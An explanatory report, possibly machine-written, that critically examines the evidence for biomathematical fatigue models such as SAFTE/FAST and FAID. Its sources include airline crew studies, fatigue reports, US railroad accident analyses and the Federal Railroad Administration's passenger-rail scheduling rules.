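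### Why averages look better than individual predictions

Suppose that a model's score has a correlation of only 0.2 with single test results. The score then explains 4% of the variation between tests (0.2 squared). The other 96% comes from everything the model leaves out, such as a noisy hotel, a strong coffee, or a person who copes unusually well with short nights. If researchers put tests with similar scores together and average them, these other influences largely cancel out, while the part that the model predicts remains. The share of variation explained becomes

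R² = s / (s + e/n)

where s is the variation that the model predicts, e is all the other variation, and n is the number of tests in each average. With a correlation of 0.2, e is 24 times as large as s.

| Tests in each average | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4% |
| 10 | 29% |
| 100 | 81% |
| 1,000 | 98% |

The model and the data are the same in every row. The formula's assumption that errors are independent is too generous, because tests by the same person share that person's habits and constitution. The principle still applies to the flight attendants, whose nine averages each covered a mean of nearly 1,200 tests. A figure of 88% on such averages could occur whether the model predicts single tests well or very poorly.

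Flynn-Evans and colleagues measured both kinds of accuracy. For individuals, they used a correlation that compares each person's tests only with that person's other tests, so that someone who is always slow does not distort it. The correlation was between 0.10 and 0.18 for the four models, so each model explained at most about 3% of the variation in a person's lapses. After 8-hour nights, the correlations were too close to zero to distinguish from chance. The typical error was about 9 lapses per test, although the crews averaged fewer than two. This is probably because most tests produced few lapses, a small number produced a great many, and the models could not identify the tests with many lapses.

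People responded very differently to the same schedule. The best-performing third of crew members did about as well after 5-hour nights as after 8-hour nights, while the worst-performing third did clearly worse after the shorter nights. Gregory and colleagues also plotted resilient and vulnerable pilots separately, and concluded that the models were "not appropriate for individual-level modeling".

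The three-process model predicted single ratings better in the study by Ingre and colleagues than in the space mission. Predictions based only on each crew member's usual sleepiness had a typical error of 1.66 points on the KSS. Adding the best version of the model reduced the error to 1.42 points, so the model explained about 27% of the variation in a person's ratings. The difference between the studies may come partly from the schedules. Airline crews worked at all hours, which produces large swings in predicted sleepiness, while the space crews slept every night. Ingre and colleagues also fitted the conversion to KSS on the same ratings they used to measure the error, so the error would probably be somewhat larger for a new airline.

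An error of 1.42 points is large for a planner with a limit of 7. Lowering the limit on the average score to 5.9 would allow only for steady differences between people, but the same person's ratings also vary from one occasion to the next. Together, these give a spread of about 1.65 points. If the errors follow a bell curve, more than a third of the ratings on a schedule with an average of 5.9 would be 7 or worse. Some of this variation is noise in how people use the scale, so fewer than a third may really be that sleepy, but a planner can't tell how many from the score.

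Ingre and colleagues also tested the model without sleep logs, using its own estimates of when crews slept. The crews were asleep for 79% of the time the model classified as sleep and 12% of the time it classified as waking. The typical error in predicted sleepiness rose only from 1.42 to 1.46 points, so estimated sleep is nearly as good as a log for predicting the average rating. The result is less reassuring for a fatigue threshold, which depends on the worst duties, where a missed nap or a short night matters most.

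### The Brazilian studies

SAFTE had a less favourable result in a study of airline crew in Brazil. Rodrigues, Furlan and colleagues (2025), in *Aircrew rostering workload patterns and associated fatigue and sleepiness scores*, matched crew members' rosters with one questionnaire from each person, which included Samn-Perelli and KSS ratings. They used SAFTE-FAST, the current version of the software, to calculate scores for the time when each person answered. In 47 of the 263 cases, the software predicted that the person was asleep at that time. The researchers excluded these cases, so the remaining 216 did not include the most obvious errors in the sleep estimates.

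For those 216 people, the correlations between ratings and SAFTE's scores ranged from 0.17 to 0.32 in absolute value. When the researchers averaged the scores of people who gave the same rating, the averages fitted straight lines, as averaging would be expected to produce, but the lines were nearly flat. The average effectiveness score was 97.7 for people who rated themselves extremely alert and 94.7 for people fighting sleep, so someone struggling to stay awake would typically have scored almost 18 points above the limit of 77. Rodrigues and colleagues take this as evidence of many false negatives and warn against relying on the software alone to rule out high fatigue.

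Part of the flatness comes from the method. Single ratings are noisy, and that noise flattens a line drawn against them even if the model is perfect. Each person also answered only once, and not necessarily on a working day. But the score that matters for a safety limit is the one sleepy people receive, and it was high in this sample.

One result from the same data favours the model. The researchers divided the day into four six-hour blocks and compared the inverse of the average score in each block with the rate of pilot errors that an earlier study had found in 155,327 flight hours at a large Brazilian airline. The two patterns agreed within the margins of error. But the comparison uses only four averages with wide margins, from different crews almost two decades apart, so it supports little beyond the model's daily rhythm.

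SAFTE underestimated how tired crews felt between 6 p.m. and midnight, and SAFE also underestimated fatigue in the evening. In the simulated mission, crews who had slept 5 hours performed worse before bed than all four models predicted. The causes may differ. Rodrigues and colleagues suspect workload, which the effectiveness score leaves out, while Flynn-Evans and colleagues suggest accumulated sleep loss. Late-evening duties are worth checking by other means, whichever model a planner uses.

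Workload measures predicted the ratings about as well as the fatigue model did. The number of flights in the previous seven days correlated at 0.26 with Samn-Perelli ratings, compared with 0.24 for SAFTE's effectiveness score and 0.32 for its sleep reservoir. People with more than the average 25.4 hours of duty in those seven days were 2.8 times as likely to report a KSS of 7 or higher. They were also 7.1 times as likely to give a Samn-Perelli rating of 6 or 7, though with so few high ratings the true ratio could be from 1.7 to 30.

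Rodrigues and colleagues therefore propose three limits for any seven-day period: 44 hours of duty, 15 flights, and a combined total of 19 flights and waits of more than an hour between flights. Software can check these from the timetable, as it would an hours rule. In the 2023 rosters, only 6.7% of seven-day periods exceeded at least one limit. The limits are expected to lower the average of each roster's worst predicted fatigue rating by only about 2.5%, with a larger effect on the most extreme rosters. These predictions come from fitting straight lines to data from 263 people and applying them to 7,149 rosters. Nobody has yet measured crews working under the limits.

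*Evaluating the root causes of fatigue and associated risk factors* (Rodrigues, Fischer and colleagues, 2022), an earlier study, shows how much estimated fatigue depends on assumptions about sleep. The researchers ran 8,476 rosters through SAFTE-FAST and asked 796 crew members about their habits. The standard settings assumed afternoon naps before night shifts, an early bedtime before early starts, and an hour's commute. Of those who answered, 46% said they did not usually nap before night shifts, about a third did not go to bed early, and a quarter had a two-hour commute. The researchers changed the settings for these crew members to match their answers, one habit at a time, and compared the fatigue hazard area, which adds up how far and for how long scores fall below 77 during take-offs and landings.

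| Change for the people concerned | Increase in fatigue hazard area |
|---|---|
| No nap before night shifts | 43–63% |
| No early bedtime before early starts | 35–54% |
| Commute of two hours instead of one | 14–21% |

This study shows that a company can make the same roster look much safer by assuming that its crews nap. It did not compare the scores with measured fatigue, so it doesn't show which settings are accurate.

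### Pilots' fatigue reports

Fatigue reports, which airlines already collect, are another kind of evidence. A pilot who feels too tired to complete a duty safely can submit one, much like calling in sick. In *Evaluation of a Biomathematical Modeling Software Tool for the Prediction of Risk*, Devine and colleagues (2025) used a month of these reports from a large US airline to test Insights, a SAFTE-FAST tool that looks for patterns of duties that repeatedly produce high fatigue risk. They gave it the narrow-body fleet's rosters for September 2023 and checked whether it flagged the duties that had led to reports.

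| | Planned duties | Completed duties |
|---|---|---|
| Duties | 78,061 | 82,612 |
| Duties with a fatigue report | 157 | 235 |
| Of those, flagged by Insights | 33 | 6 |
| Odds ratio | 3.04 | 0.41 |

The odds ratio is the odds of a report on a flagged duty divided by the odds on an unflagged one, so 1 would mean that the flags carried no information. For planned duties, the ratio implies that Insights flagged about 8% of the roster. Flagging that many at random would have caught about 13 of the reported duties. Insights caught 33 but missed the other 124, or 79%. Only about one in 190 flagged duties drew a report, so a planner who banned every flagged duty would rule out a great deal of work that would not have led to a report.

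On completed duties, the tool did worse than chance. Devine and colleagues found that completed duties started later and were shorter than planned ones, and they suggest that the airline changed some duties in response to the reports. If so, planned rosters are a fairer test of the tool. But at least 78 of the reports could be matched only with a completed schedule, which suggests that many tired pilots were working duties that weren't in the original plan.

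Fatigue reports are a poor record of who was tired. Pilots at this airline submitted them for about one completed duty in 350, whereas EASA's aircrew reported a KSS of 7 or worse on 16% of daytime duties. Most tired pilots evidently fly without reporting, so many of the flags on duties with no report may have been correct, and the tool may have missed far more than 124 duties. The airline also uses SAFTE-FAST to check planned rosters. If planners had already removed the worst duties, only the less obvious cases were left for the tool to find.

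### Judging a validation claim

When a supplier says that its model is validated, a buyer can ask four things.

1. **Who paid for the test, and who ran it?** The Institutes for Behavior Resources supplies SAFTE-FAST, and its staff led both the flight attendant study, which the US aviation regulator funded, and the Insights study. Several authors of the Brazilian studies belong to aircrew associations, and Brazil's regulator was considering longer duty limits when the second appeared. Such ties don't make a result wrong (the Insights paper published the 0.41), but independent confirmation is worth more.

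2. **Did the researchers measure sleep or assume it?** A test with recorded sleep checks the equations. For a planning system, the test that matters is one in which the software also has to estimate sleep. The 88% from the flight attendants does not cover that step.

3. **Did the schedules resemble the ones to be planned?** IATA insists that any limit on a fatigue score must be validated in the operation that will use it. In practice, users often borrow evidence. *The Sleep of Shift Workers in a Remote Mining Operation*, the protocol for a trial at a mine, plans to score miners' rosters with SAFTE and cites tests on railways and airlines as its validation. The three-process model has a broader record: according to Ingre and colleagues, studies of many kinds of shift work have found its predictions accurate for groups. A bus company or hospital would still need evidence from its own shifts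 before relying on a particular threshold.

4. **Did anyone count the misses?** A correlation doesn't reveal how many dangerously tired people received a passing score. That requires choosing a threshold, measuring everyone, including people the model passed, and counting.

| Test | Model | Sleep data | Schedules | Misses counted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roma and colleagues | SAFTE | Wrist recorders | US flight attendants' normal work | No |
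| Flynn-Evans and colleagues | Four models | Set by the experiment | Day work after short nights | No |
| Ingre and colleagues | Three-process | Logs, then estimates | Airline flights at all hours | No, but gave the error for single ratings |
| Gregory and colleagues | SAFTE | Diaries | Short-haul flights | No |
| Rodrigues and colleagues (2025) | SAFTE | Estimates | Short- and medium-haul flights in Brazil | Inferred from average scores |
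| Devine and colleagues | SAFTE-FAST Insights | Estimates | One US airline's narrow-body fleet | Yes, but only for pilots who reported fatigue |

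## Testing a fatigue model against accident records

Fatigue limits are meant to prevent accidents, but accident reports rarely mention fatigue. US railroads have a cause code for an employee who fell asleep. Raslear, Gertler and DiFiore (2013), in *Work schedules, sleep, fatigue, and accidents in the US railroad industry*, note that very few accidents carry it. The US Federal Railroad Administration, which regulates rail safety, therefore tests fatigue models indirectly. It checks whether the share of accidents that happen when a model rates crews as tired is larger than the share of working time they spend in that state.

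### The procedure, with Model X

The Federal Railroad Administration's *Criteria and Procedures for Validating Biomathematical Models of Human Performance and Fatigue* sets two conditions. First, a model's scores must respond to lost sleep, time of day, recovery sleep and sleep inertia much as people do in laboratory studies. The agency accepts that six models from the 2002 workshop, including SAFTE, FAID and the three-process model, meet this condition. Second, the scores must predict accidents that the railroad attributed to human error and must not predict accidents caused by track or equipment.

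For the accident test, the agency provides a database with the work histories of 2,673 locomotive crew members over the 30 days before an accident. It has 732 cases from human-factors accidents and 1,944 from other accidents, counting three people twice because they had two accidents. The agency demonstrates the test with an invented Model X, whose scores run from 50 for a rested person to 150 for an exhausted one.

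The tester divides the scale into six bins. The lowest bin holds the scores of people who can sleep eight hours or more at night, such as those with nine-to-five jobs. The highest holds scores like those of someone awake for 42.5 hours. The model then scores all 528,782 hours of work in the histories and each crew member's fatigue at the time of the accident.

| Model X score | Up to 60 | 61–70 | 71–80 | 81–90 | 91–100 | Over 100 |
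|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work time | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Share of human-factors cases | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Share of other cases | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Risk ratio, human factors | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 1.17 | 2.00 | 2.75 |
| Risk ratio, other | 0.88 | 1.09 | 1.25 | 0.92 | 1.19 | 0.75 |

The risk ratio is the share of accidents in a bin divided by the share of work time in it. A ratio of 1 means accidents happened in that bin as often as chance would predict. Crews spent 4% of their working time in the top bin, and 11% of the people in human-factors accidents were in it at the time, so the ratio is 0.11/0.04 = 2.75. The method needs no records from crews without accidents, because the 30 days before each accident show how much ordinary work people did at each score.

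Track and equipment accidents serve as the control. Crew fatigue does not crack rails, so a score that measures only fatigue should not predict cracked rails. But fatigue scores are usually high at night, when cold or heavier traffic could cause more accidents of every kind. If the risk ratio rises with the score only for human-factors accidents, fatigue becomes a better explanation than cold or traffic. The control can't rule out something that increases human error alone, such as darkness. Fatigue may also affect the control accidents, since an alert crew might notice a defect that a tired crew would miss.

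Next, the tester correlates the six ratios with the midpoints of the bins. For Model X, the correlation is 0.96 for human-factors accidents and −0.36 for the others. With six points, a correlation must be stronger than 0.811 in either direction to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Model X passes both halves of the test because only its correlation for human-factors accidents is significant. The control half is easy to pass, since the test would treat even a correlation of 0.75 for equipment accidents as no relationship.

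To find a threshold, the tester calculates the cumulative risk above a given score, which is the share of human-factors accidents that happened above it divided by the share of time crews spent above it. On Model X, crews spent 60% of their time above 60, and 70% of the human-factors accidents happened there, so the cumulative risk is 0.70/0.60 = 1.17. It increases to 1.35 above a score of 70, 1.67 above 80 and 2.33 above 90. A 95% confidence interval for a share of 70% among 732 people runs from about 67% to 73%, which puts the cumulative risk above 60 between 1.11 and 1.22. The threshold is the lowest score at which the whole interval lies above both 1 and the average for the other accidents, 0.96. For Model X, the threshold is 60.

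The agency also limits duration, because risk depends on how long people are tired as well as how tired they are. Crews in the same database spent 60% of their time above 60 on Model X, so an acceptable schedule must keep that share below 60%. By the same reasoning, the agency allows less than 20% of work time below 70 in FAST. Both limits therefore equal the typical exposure of crews who had accidents. They also do not account for how far scores go past the threshold. A Model X schedule with half its hours at 110 would pass, while the agency's own example, a split daytime shift that never scores above 71, fails because about 80% of its hours are above 60. On a 40-hour week, the FAST limit would allow almost a full night shift at even the lowest scores.

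### The SAFTE result

Hursh and colleagues developed the method when they tested SAFTE for their 2006 railroad report. Five large freight railroads supplied records of 405 human-factors accidents and 1,015 track and equipment accidents from January 2003 to June 2005. The researchers left out errors by maintenance and signal workers, which the train crew's fatigue could not explain. They obtained usable histories for 2,843 of the 2,962 crew members and ran 57,537 shifts through FAST. They kept SAFTE's default settings rather than fitting the model to the accidents it had to predict.

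In FAST, a lower score means more fatigue. The risk ratio for human-factors accidents rose as the score fell, with a correlation of −0.93. For other accidents, the correlation was −0.14, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the lowest bin (scores of 50 or less), the difference in risk between the two kinds of accident was larger than chance would explain.

The table gives the cumulative results for human-factors accidents. Hursh and colleagues did not calculate the last column, but it can be derived from their counts. It shows the share of these accidents that would disappear if work at those scores became only as risky as all other work.

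| FAST score | Share of work time | Share of human-factors cases | Risk compared with chance | Cases avoided at the risk of other work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 or less | 58% | 65% | +11% | 16% |
| 80 or less | 35% | 40% | +14% | 7% |
| 70 or less | 19% | 23% | +21% | 5% |
| 60 or less | 7% | 10% | +39% | 3% |
| 50 or less | 2.7% | 4.5% | +65% | 2% |

Hursh and colleagues found no score at which risk suddenly rises. They singled out 70 because below it the risk of human-factors accidents was reliably higher than both chance and the risk of other accidents. They equated a score of 70 with a blood alcohol level of 0.08%, but said that choosing the score at which risk becomes intolerable was an economic, operational and safety decision outside their study. In their fuller 2008 report, they add that crews may do some work safely below 70.

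The types of error behind the accidents also support the model. Hursh and colleagues found that accidents where the model's score was 70 or less had 24% of all the human-factors cause codes in the study, but 39% of the codes for ignoring a stop signal (12 of 31) and 38% of those for mistakes over permission to use the main track (15 of 40). Inattention could plausibly explain both types of error. But the researchers listed the ten most overrepresented codes after seeing the results, and seven of the ten had fewer than 20 cases, so some would probably have stood out by chance. They said the sample was too small for a test of significance.

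They also compared the model with time of day alone. Human-factors risk by time of day followed SAFTE's daily rhythm, with a correlation of 0.71, but it was less than 20% higher in the worst three-hour period, compared with 65% higher at scores of 50 or less. This comparison favors the model, because those scores cover only 2.7% of work time, while a three-hour period covers about an eighth of the day. Risk was 39% higher at scores of 60 or less, which cover 7% of work time, and 21% higher at scores of 70 or less, which cover 19%. The model therefore seems to do better than time of day mainly in identifying the small share of work time with the highest risk.

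### What a threshold of 70 buys

The 5% in the table is the share of human-factors cases that would not have occurred if the case rate at 70 or less had matched the rate above 70. Crews spent 81% of their work time above 70 and had 77.3% of the cases there, a ratio of 0.954. At that ratio, the 19% of work time at 70 or less would have produced 18.1% of the cases instead of 22.7%. The difference is 4.6 percentage points, or about 34 of the 731 cases in the table. At two crew members per accident, that is about 17 accidents on five railroads in two and a half years.

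An optimizer might not achieve even that. The calculation assumes that the banned hours become as safe as the average hour above 70, but a program looking for the cheapest legal roster would probably move many of them to just above the limit. Subtracting one row of the cumulative table from the next gives the risk ratio for each band of scores:

| FAST score | Risk ratio, human factors |
|---|---|
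| Over 90 | 0.84 |
| 80–90 | 1.07 |
| 70–80 | 1.06 |
| 60–70 | 1.10 |
| 50–60 | 1.22 |
| 50 or less | 1.65 |

These ratios are approximate because the published figures are rounded, but they are nearly flat between 60 and 90, so moving an hour of work from a score of 65 to 75 would hardly change the risk. If every hour at 70 or less moved into the band from 70 to 80, about 3% of the cases would disappear instead of 5%. Most of the benefit comes from eliminating scores below 60, and a hard limit at 60 would affect little more than a third as much work as one at 70.

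The absolute risk is also very small. Hursh and colleagues estimated that the chance of a fatigue-caused accident for one worker on one shift has four or five zeros after the decimal point. If the chance on an ordinary shift were 1 in 100,000, a 21% increase would raise it to about 1.2 in 100,000. A hard limit at 70 would therefore forbid many shifts that would have ended safely.

The 5% is an estimate of what a limit based on work schedules could do, not of how many accidents fatigue causes. The database lists duty times, typical call times and average commutes. If a crew member was up all night with a sick child and had an accident the next morning, the accident counted as happening to a rested person. Such mistakes reduce the difference between the bins and make fatigue look less dangerous than it is.

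### The weak points of the accident evidence

The correlation of −0.93 comes from only six points, so by the usual formula it is compatible with a true value anywhere between about −0.5 and −0.99. The control correlation of −0.14 is compatible with anything from −0.86 to +0.76, so the test couldn't rule out a strong relationship with equipment accidents. Averaging over bins also hides how poorly a score predicts any single case, as it did with the flight attendants' reaction times. Hursh and colleagues warned against using a model with only schedule data to judge whether a particular person was tired.

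The confidence intervals at the threshold may be too narrow because the study counted each crew member as a separate case. Most accidents involved two people on the same train, who had often worked similar hours. With 731 independent cases, the interval for the cumulative risk at 70 or less runs from about 1.05 to 1.38. If the two people on each train always had the same score, the sample would be half as large, and the lower end would fall just below 1. Real crews are somewhere in between. Even with the halved sample, the intervals at 60 and at 50 would stay just above 1.

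The headline figures exclude consistent night workers. Hursh and colleagues separately analyzed the 161 of 2,836 workers who started at least half their shifts between 10 p.m. and 4 a.m. These workers spent about 70% of their time at scores below 80, compared with 35% for everyone else, so judging their accidents against the others' working time would have inflated the estimated risk. Human-factors accidents made up 36% of the night workers' accidents and 27% of the others', as one would expect if night work causes fatigue. But within the night group, the score did not reliably predict which hours were dangerous. The trend was weaker for human-factors accidents than for other accidents, the reverse of what a valid model should produce.

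The database for testing other models probably leaves out the same 161 people, since it contains almost exactly the 2,675 who remain when they are subtracted from 2,836. With so few night workers, the separate analysis could easily have missed a real effect. Still, this study provides no accident evidence for a SAFTE threshold at a hospital or depot with a permanent night shift.

The threshold also depends on assumptions about sleep. The accident study used the original AutoSleep settings, which Gertler and colleagues later revised to match data from wrist recorders. The same roster can score differently under the two settings, so a score of 70 today may not correspond to a 70 in the accident study. Hursh and colleagues anticipated this problem and wrote that better sleep estimates might make risk estimates more accurate.

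They also acknowledged that the study related work schedules to accidents without measuring sleep or performance. Some other feature of the schedules could be the real cause. They argued that this might not matter if removing the risky schedules made the railroad safer, and said the results justified trying to remove them. That argument is reasonable for a railroad that reviews its schedules by hand, but riskier for an optimizer, which could find schedules that improve the score without changing whatever causes the accidents.

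### Rare accidents and expensive ones

A limit that prevents 5% of accidents is worth more if those are the worst accidents. In *Analysis of the Relationship between Operator Effectiveness Measures and Economic Impacts*, Hursh, Fanzone and Raslear (2011) estimated the cost of 350 human-factors accidents and 958 others from the same five railroads. They took property damage from the accident reports, valued each death at $6 million, and estimated the cost of each injury from the number of workdays lost.

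Human-factors accidents cost an average of $1.59 million when the crew's average score was 70 or less and $0.60 million when it was higher. They were also 62% more frequent at scores of 70 or less. The expected cost of accidents per hour of work was therefore 4.3 times as high at those scores as at higher ones.

The 62% is much higher than the 21% in the 2006 study, partly because the definitions differ. The 2011 figure compares work at scores of 70 or less with work above 70, while the 2006 figure compares it with all work. On the 2011 definition, the 2006 counts give about 27%. The 2011 study also used a cleaned data set and gave each accident the crew's average score. By its counts, 95 of the 350 human-factors accidents happened at 70 or less, and reducing the risk of that work to the level of the rest would have avoided about 10% of the 350, rather than 5%. However, the study compared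 crew averages with the work time of individuals, so the two parts of its ratio aren't measured on quite the same basis.

The difference in cost is less certain than the difference in frequency. Half of the human-factors accidents cost less than $40,000, so a few expensive accidents determine the averages. The 1,308 accidents killed 15 people in total, so a single accident with several deaths could change the result considerably. The researchers also chose as cut points the scores at which costs differed most, which tends to exaggerate the difference. The largest gap in property damage was at a score of 77. Including casualties moved it close to 70, the threshold the agency was then considering.

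Counting expensive accidents is a steadier test than averaging accident costs. At scores of 70 or less, 42 of the 95 accidents (44%) cost more than $80,000, compared with 84 of 255 (33%) at higher scores. Hursh and colleagues reported a 0.035 probability of getting at least 42 by chance. That figure is one-sided, and a two-sided test on the same counts gives about 0.06. So it's plausible that tired crews have worse accidents, but the factor of 4.3 isn't reliable enough to decide how much a fatigue limit is worth.

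### FAID on the same database

At least two of the largest US railroads were using FAID, so the agency had it tested as well. Tabak and Raslear (2010), in *Procedures for Validation and Calibration of Human Fatigue Models*, used the same accidents after correcting duplicate and overlapping shifts, which left 366 human-factors accidents and 970 others. Following the developers' descriptions, they treated workers with FAID scores under 40 as rested and those with scores of 120 or more as severely fatigued.

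| | Human-factors accidents | Other accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of risk ratio with FAID score | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Probability of such a result by chance (p) | 0.045 | 0.071 |
| Rise in risk ratio per 10 points of FAID | 0.027 | 0.037 |
| Fitted risk ratio at a score of 40 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Fitted risk ratio at a score of 120 | 1.20 | 1.26 |

FAID passed because its correlation with human-error accidents was significant at the 0.05 level (p = 0.045) and its correlation with track and equipment accidents was not (p = 0.071). This is a poor reason to call the model valid, because the two correlations are almost the same and six data points are too few to distinguish them. According to the fitted lines, a high FAID score predicts track and equipment accidents slightly better than human-error accidents.

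Hursh and colleagues had set a stricter standard for SAFTE, which also required human-factors accidents to have a higher risk than other accidents at high levels of fatigue. SAFTE met that requirement. The FAID test did not include it, and at high FAID scores the fitted risk is lower for human-factors accidents than for other accidents. FAID's scores may reflect something about busy schedules that makes all accidents more likely, tired crews may contribute to equipment accidents, or six points may be too few to show a real difference. None of these explanations supports treating a FAID score as a measure of accident risk from fatigue.

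The next step failed outright. None of the confidence intervals for cumulative human-factors risk was above 1, so Tabak and Raslear could not find a fatigue threshold in the accident data. The procedure allows for this case. If a model has no threshold of its own, the tester may translate one from a model that has, and FAST was the only candidate. They scored the same working hours with both models, averaged the scores in bands, and fitted a line:

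FAID score = 149 − 1.227 × FAST score

A FAST score of 70 corresponds to about 63 on this line. Tabak and Raslear calculated an exact threshold of 63.18 and rounded it to 60. The Federal Railroad Administration adopted 60 as its threshold, with less than 20% of work time allowed above it.

The method is less precise than the decimals suggest. The line combines two sets of averages, one that groups the hours by FAST score and one that groups them by FAID score. Used separately, the sets put the threshold at about 59 when predicting FAID from FAST and about 75 when predicting FAST from FAID. Each of these lines fits its six averages almost perfectly, with a correlation of −0.99. Tabak and Raslear combined the two sets as a reasonable compromise, but FAID's threshold contains no accident evidence beyond what FAST provides.

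### How far the two models disagree

FAID and FAST agree well on average but not on individual hours. Tabak and Raslear reported the mean and the standard deviation (the typical distance from the mean) of the FAST scores within each band of FAID scores. The last column of the table shows the estimated share of hours that FAST would score below 70, assuming the scores follow a bell curve.

| FAID score | Mean FAST score | Standard deviation | Estimated share below 70 on FAST |
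|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 90 | 9 | 1% |
| 40–50 | 85 | 10 | 7% |
| 50–60 | 80 | 12 | 20% |
| 60–70 | 75 | 13 | 35% |
| 70–80 | 69 | 14 | 53% |
| 80 or more | 59 | 17 | 74% |

With a FAID limit of 60, a planner would accept all the hours in the third row, about a fifth of which fail the FAST limit, and reject the hours in the fourth row, about two thirds of which would pass it. Even among the hours that FAID rates as most tiring, about a quarter would pass the FAST limit. Among hours in the same band of FAST scores, FAID scores have a standard deviation of 16 to 21 points, about half the 40-point gap between FAID's highest scores for a nine-to-five week and for a five-day rotation through morning, afternoon and night shifts. Tabak and Raslear concluded that linking the two scores for individuals was not feasible.

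The models received the same duty times, so the disagreement comes from the models themselves. FAST uses estimated sleep, while FAID uses only hours of work. At most one can be right about a given hour, and the accident data are too coarse to show which. A company that replaced one with the other as a hard constraint would get different rosters, even if both thresholds met the regulator's procedure.

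Models that agree on average can also share the same error. Sherry and Philbrick (2017), in *Modelling the effectiveness of fatigue countermeasures in rail operations*, report that comparisons found little difference between the models, and that none was good at predicting the effects of restricted sleep, which is typical in rail work. Hursh and colleagues had cited a comparison from the 2002 workshop in which SAFTE had the lowest error of six models. Both findings can be true if the errors were similar and large. In that case, a FAID threshold taken from FAST also includes FAST's errors about crews who sleep too little for weeks at a time.

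Before the American test appeared, the Australian rail regulator ITSR had warned that FAID scores below 80 don't prove that a person is unimpaired, and that nobody had established whether the scores could predict accidents. It also advised against using models of group averages as the sole basis for decisions about individual workers. Tabak and Raslear presented their study as an answer to the points about accidents and calibration. The study answers them only in part, because of the control result and the borrowed threshold, and it supports the warning about individuals.

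### Other railroad workers, trucks and aircraft

Raslear and colleagues compared the crews in the accident study with railroad workers in general. They combined five surveys in which 1,573 workers logged their work and sleep for two weeks, and scored the logs with FAST. Freight crews and dispatchers had the most fatigue exposure of the groups surveyed, but crews who had been in accidents had considerably more. Passenger train crews had the least, although they worked at much the same times of day as freight crews. The researchers suggest that passenger crews were less tired because their hours were more predictable. A typical freight crew's starting time varied by several hours from one duty to the next, while a passenger crew's varied by about one.

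The comparison with the accident crews fits the idea that fatigue contributes to accidents, but the surveyed workers recorded their sleep, while AutoSleep estimated the accident crews' sleep. AutoSleep's original settings allowed no sleep between noon and 8 p.m., which could have made the accident crews look more tired than they were. Raslear and colleagues also conclude that the probability and cost of human-factors accidents rise with fatigue exposure, and that their product rises exponentially. Their evidence on accidents builds on the FAST studies already described, so it doesn't confirm those studies independently. Thomas Raslear of the Federal Railroad Administration also co-authored the SAFTE, cost and FAID studies and wrote the agency's procedure.

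The test is difficult to repeat elsewhere, as a study of track maintenance workers shows. Kumagai and Harnett (2019), in *Data Analysis for Maintenance-of-Way Worker Fatigue*, asked passenger railroads for the ten-day schedules before 818 accidents and rule violations. Errors made a third of the schedules unusable, leaving 463 accidents and 87 incidents. The researchers scored the remaining schedules with a later version of FAID and checked twelve features, such as shifts of more than 16 hours and more than 48 hours of night work in ten days. Some schedules exceeded the limits on almost every feature.

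This finding does not establish that fatigue caused the accidents. The event descriptions were too incomplete to separate human error from other causes, so the study had no equivalent of the equipment accidents. Its comparison group was 135 schedules from one railroad, taken from workers who had an accident within about four months. Kumagai and Harnett acknowledge that these workers may have had riskier schedules than their colleagues. They also used a FAID threshold of 72, not the 60 or 63 from the earlier calibration. The study is useful for finding bad schedules, but it does not estimate how much a limit of 72 would improve safety.

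A 2004 paper by the developers of the Circadian Alertness Simulator covers the use of their model to reduce the frequency and severity of truck accidents. A company that adopts a fatigue model often changes its schedules, training and supervision at the same time, so a fall in accidents may show that the whole programme works without showing that the scores are accurate. The railroad method is better at separating the accuracy of the scores from the effect of the programme, but it requires many accidents. Hursh and colleagues calculated beforehand that they would need about 400 human-factors accidents and 1,000 others to detect a difference. Few road haulage firms could supply that many with complete work histories.

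Airline accidents are even rarer, and a single airline could never have enough of them to fill six bins. Researchers have to use more frequent events, such as the pilot errors in the Brazilian study or the fatigue reports that Devine and colleagues compared with SAFTE-FAST flags. These events are weaker evidence about crashes, but there are enough of them to analyze.

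## Getting a model accepted by rail and road regulators

The accident studies of FAST and FAID led to a US regulation. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Hours of Service of Railroad Employees* (2011) required commuter and intercity passenger railroads to score many of their crew schedules with an approved fatigue model. The agency has never required this of freight railroads. The US trucking regulator used a model to compare possible rules, but kept fixed limits on hours.

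### An alternative to more days off

The Rail Safety Improvement Act of 2008 tightened the hours rules for train crews. Anyone who started work on six days in a row had to have 48 hours off, and nobody could spend more than 276 hours a month in a railroad's service. Congress delayed these limits for passenger crews and let the Federal Railroad Administration write different rules for them. If the agency had not done so by October 16, 2011, the freight limits would have applied to passenger crews too.

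The agency surveyed passenger crews and scored their work and sleep logs with FAST. Passenger crews spent 14% of their working time at scores below 90, compared with 73% for freight crews. They spent only about 1.8% of it at scores that violated the threshold of 70. The survey's response rate was 21%, so these figures are approximate. The agency concluded that the freight limits would be largely unnecessary on passenger railroads and would miss the few risky schedules.

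The agency also estimated that the freight limits would cost passenger railroads $75.5 million over 20 years, nearly all of it for training additional engineers and conductors. The rule based on a fatigue model would cost $2.1 million. The agency expected each to prevent accidents worth about $1.2 million, less than either would cost. The model's main advantage was that it cost far less than the limits Congress had set as the default. This may help explain why a working group of railroads and unions approved the draft rule unanimously.

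### Which schedules need a score

The rule kept fixed limits on hours, which a schedule must meet whatever its fatigue score. Passenger crews may work at most 12 hours in any 24 and must have at least 8 hours off, or 10 after 12 consecutive hours on duty. After six days in a row that include night or very early work, they must have 24 hours off. Crews who work only in the daytime can work more days in a row, but if they have had fewer than two days off in 14, they must then take two together.

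The scoring procedure is in section 228.407 of title 49, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Analysis of work schedules*. A railroad does not have to score an assignment that starts no earlier than 4 a.m. and ends no later than 8 p.m. The agency based this exemption on FAST scores for the schedules that passenger railroads ran in July 2009. Even a day from 4 a.m. to 8 p.m., with 12 hours of work and a four-hour break, passed. Any assignment that extends outside those hours needs a score, unless it fits entirely inside a longer one that has already passed. For an imaginary commuter railroad, the rule would work like this:

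| Assignment | What the railroad must do |
|---|---|
| 5 a.m. to 1 p.m. | Nothing, because the assignment is exempt |
| 1 p.m. to 9.30 p.m. | Score it; if it passes, treat it as daytime work |
| 3 p.m. to 9.30 p.m. | Nothing, if the 1 p.m. assignment passed |
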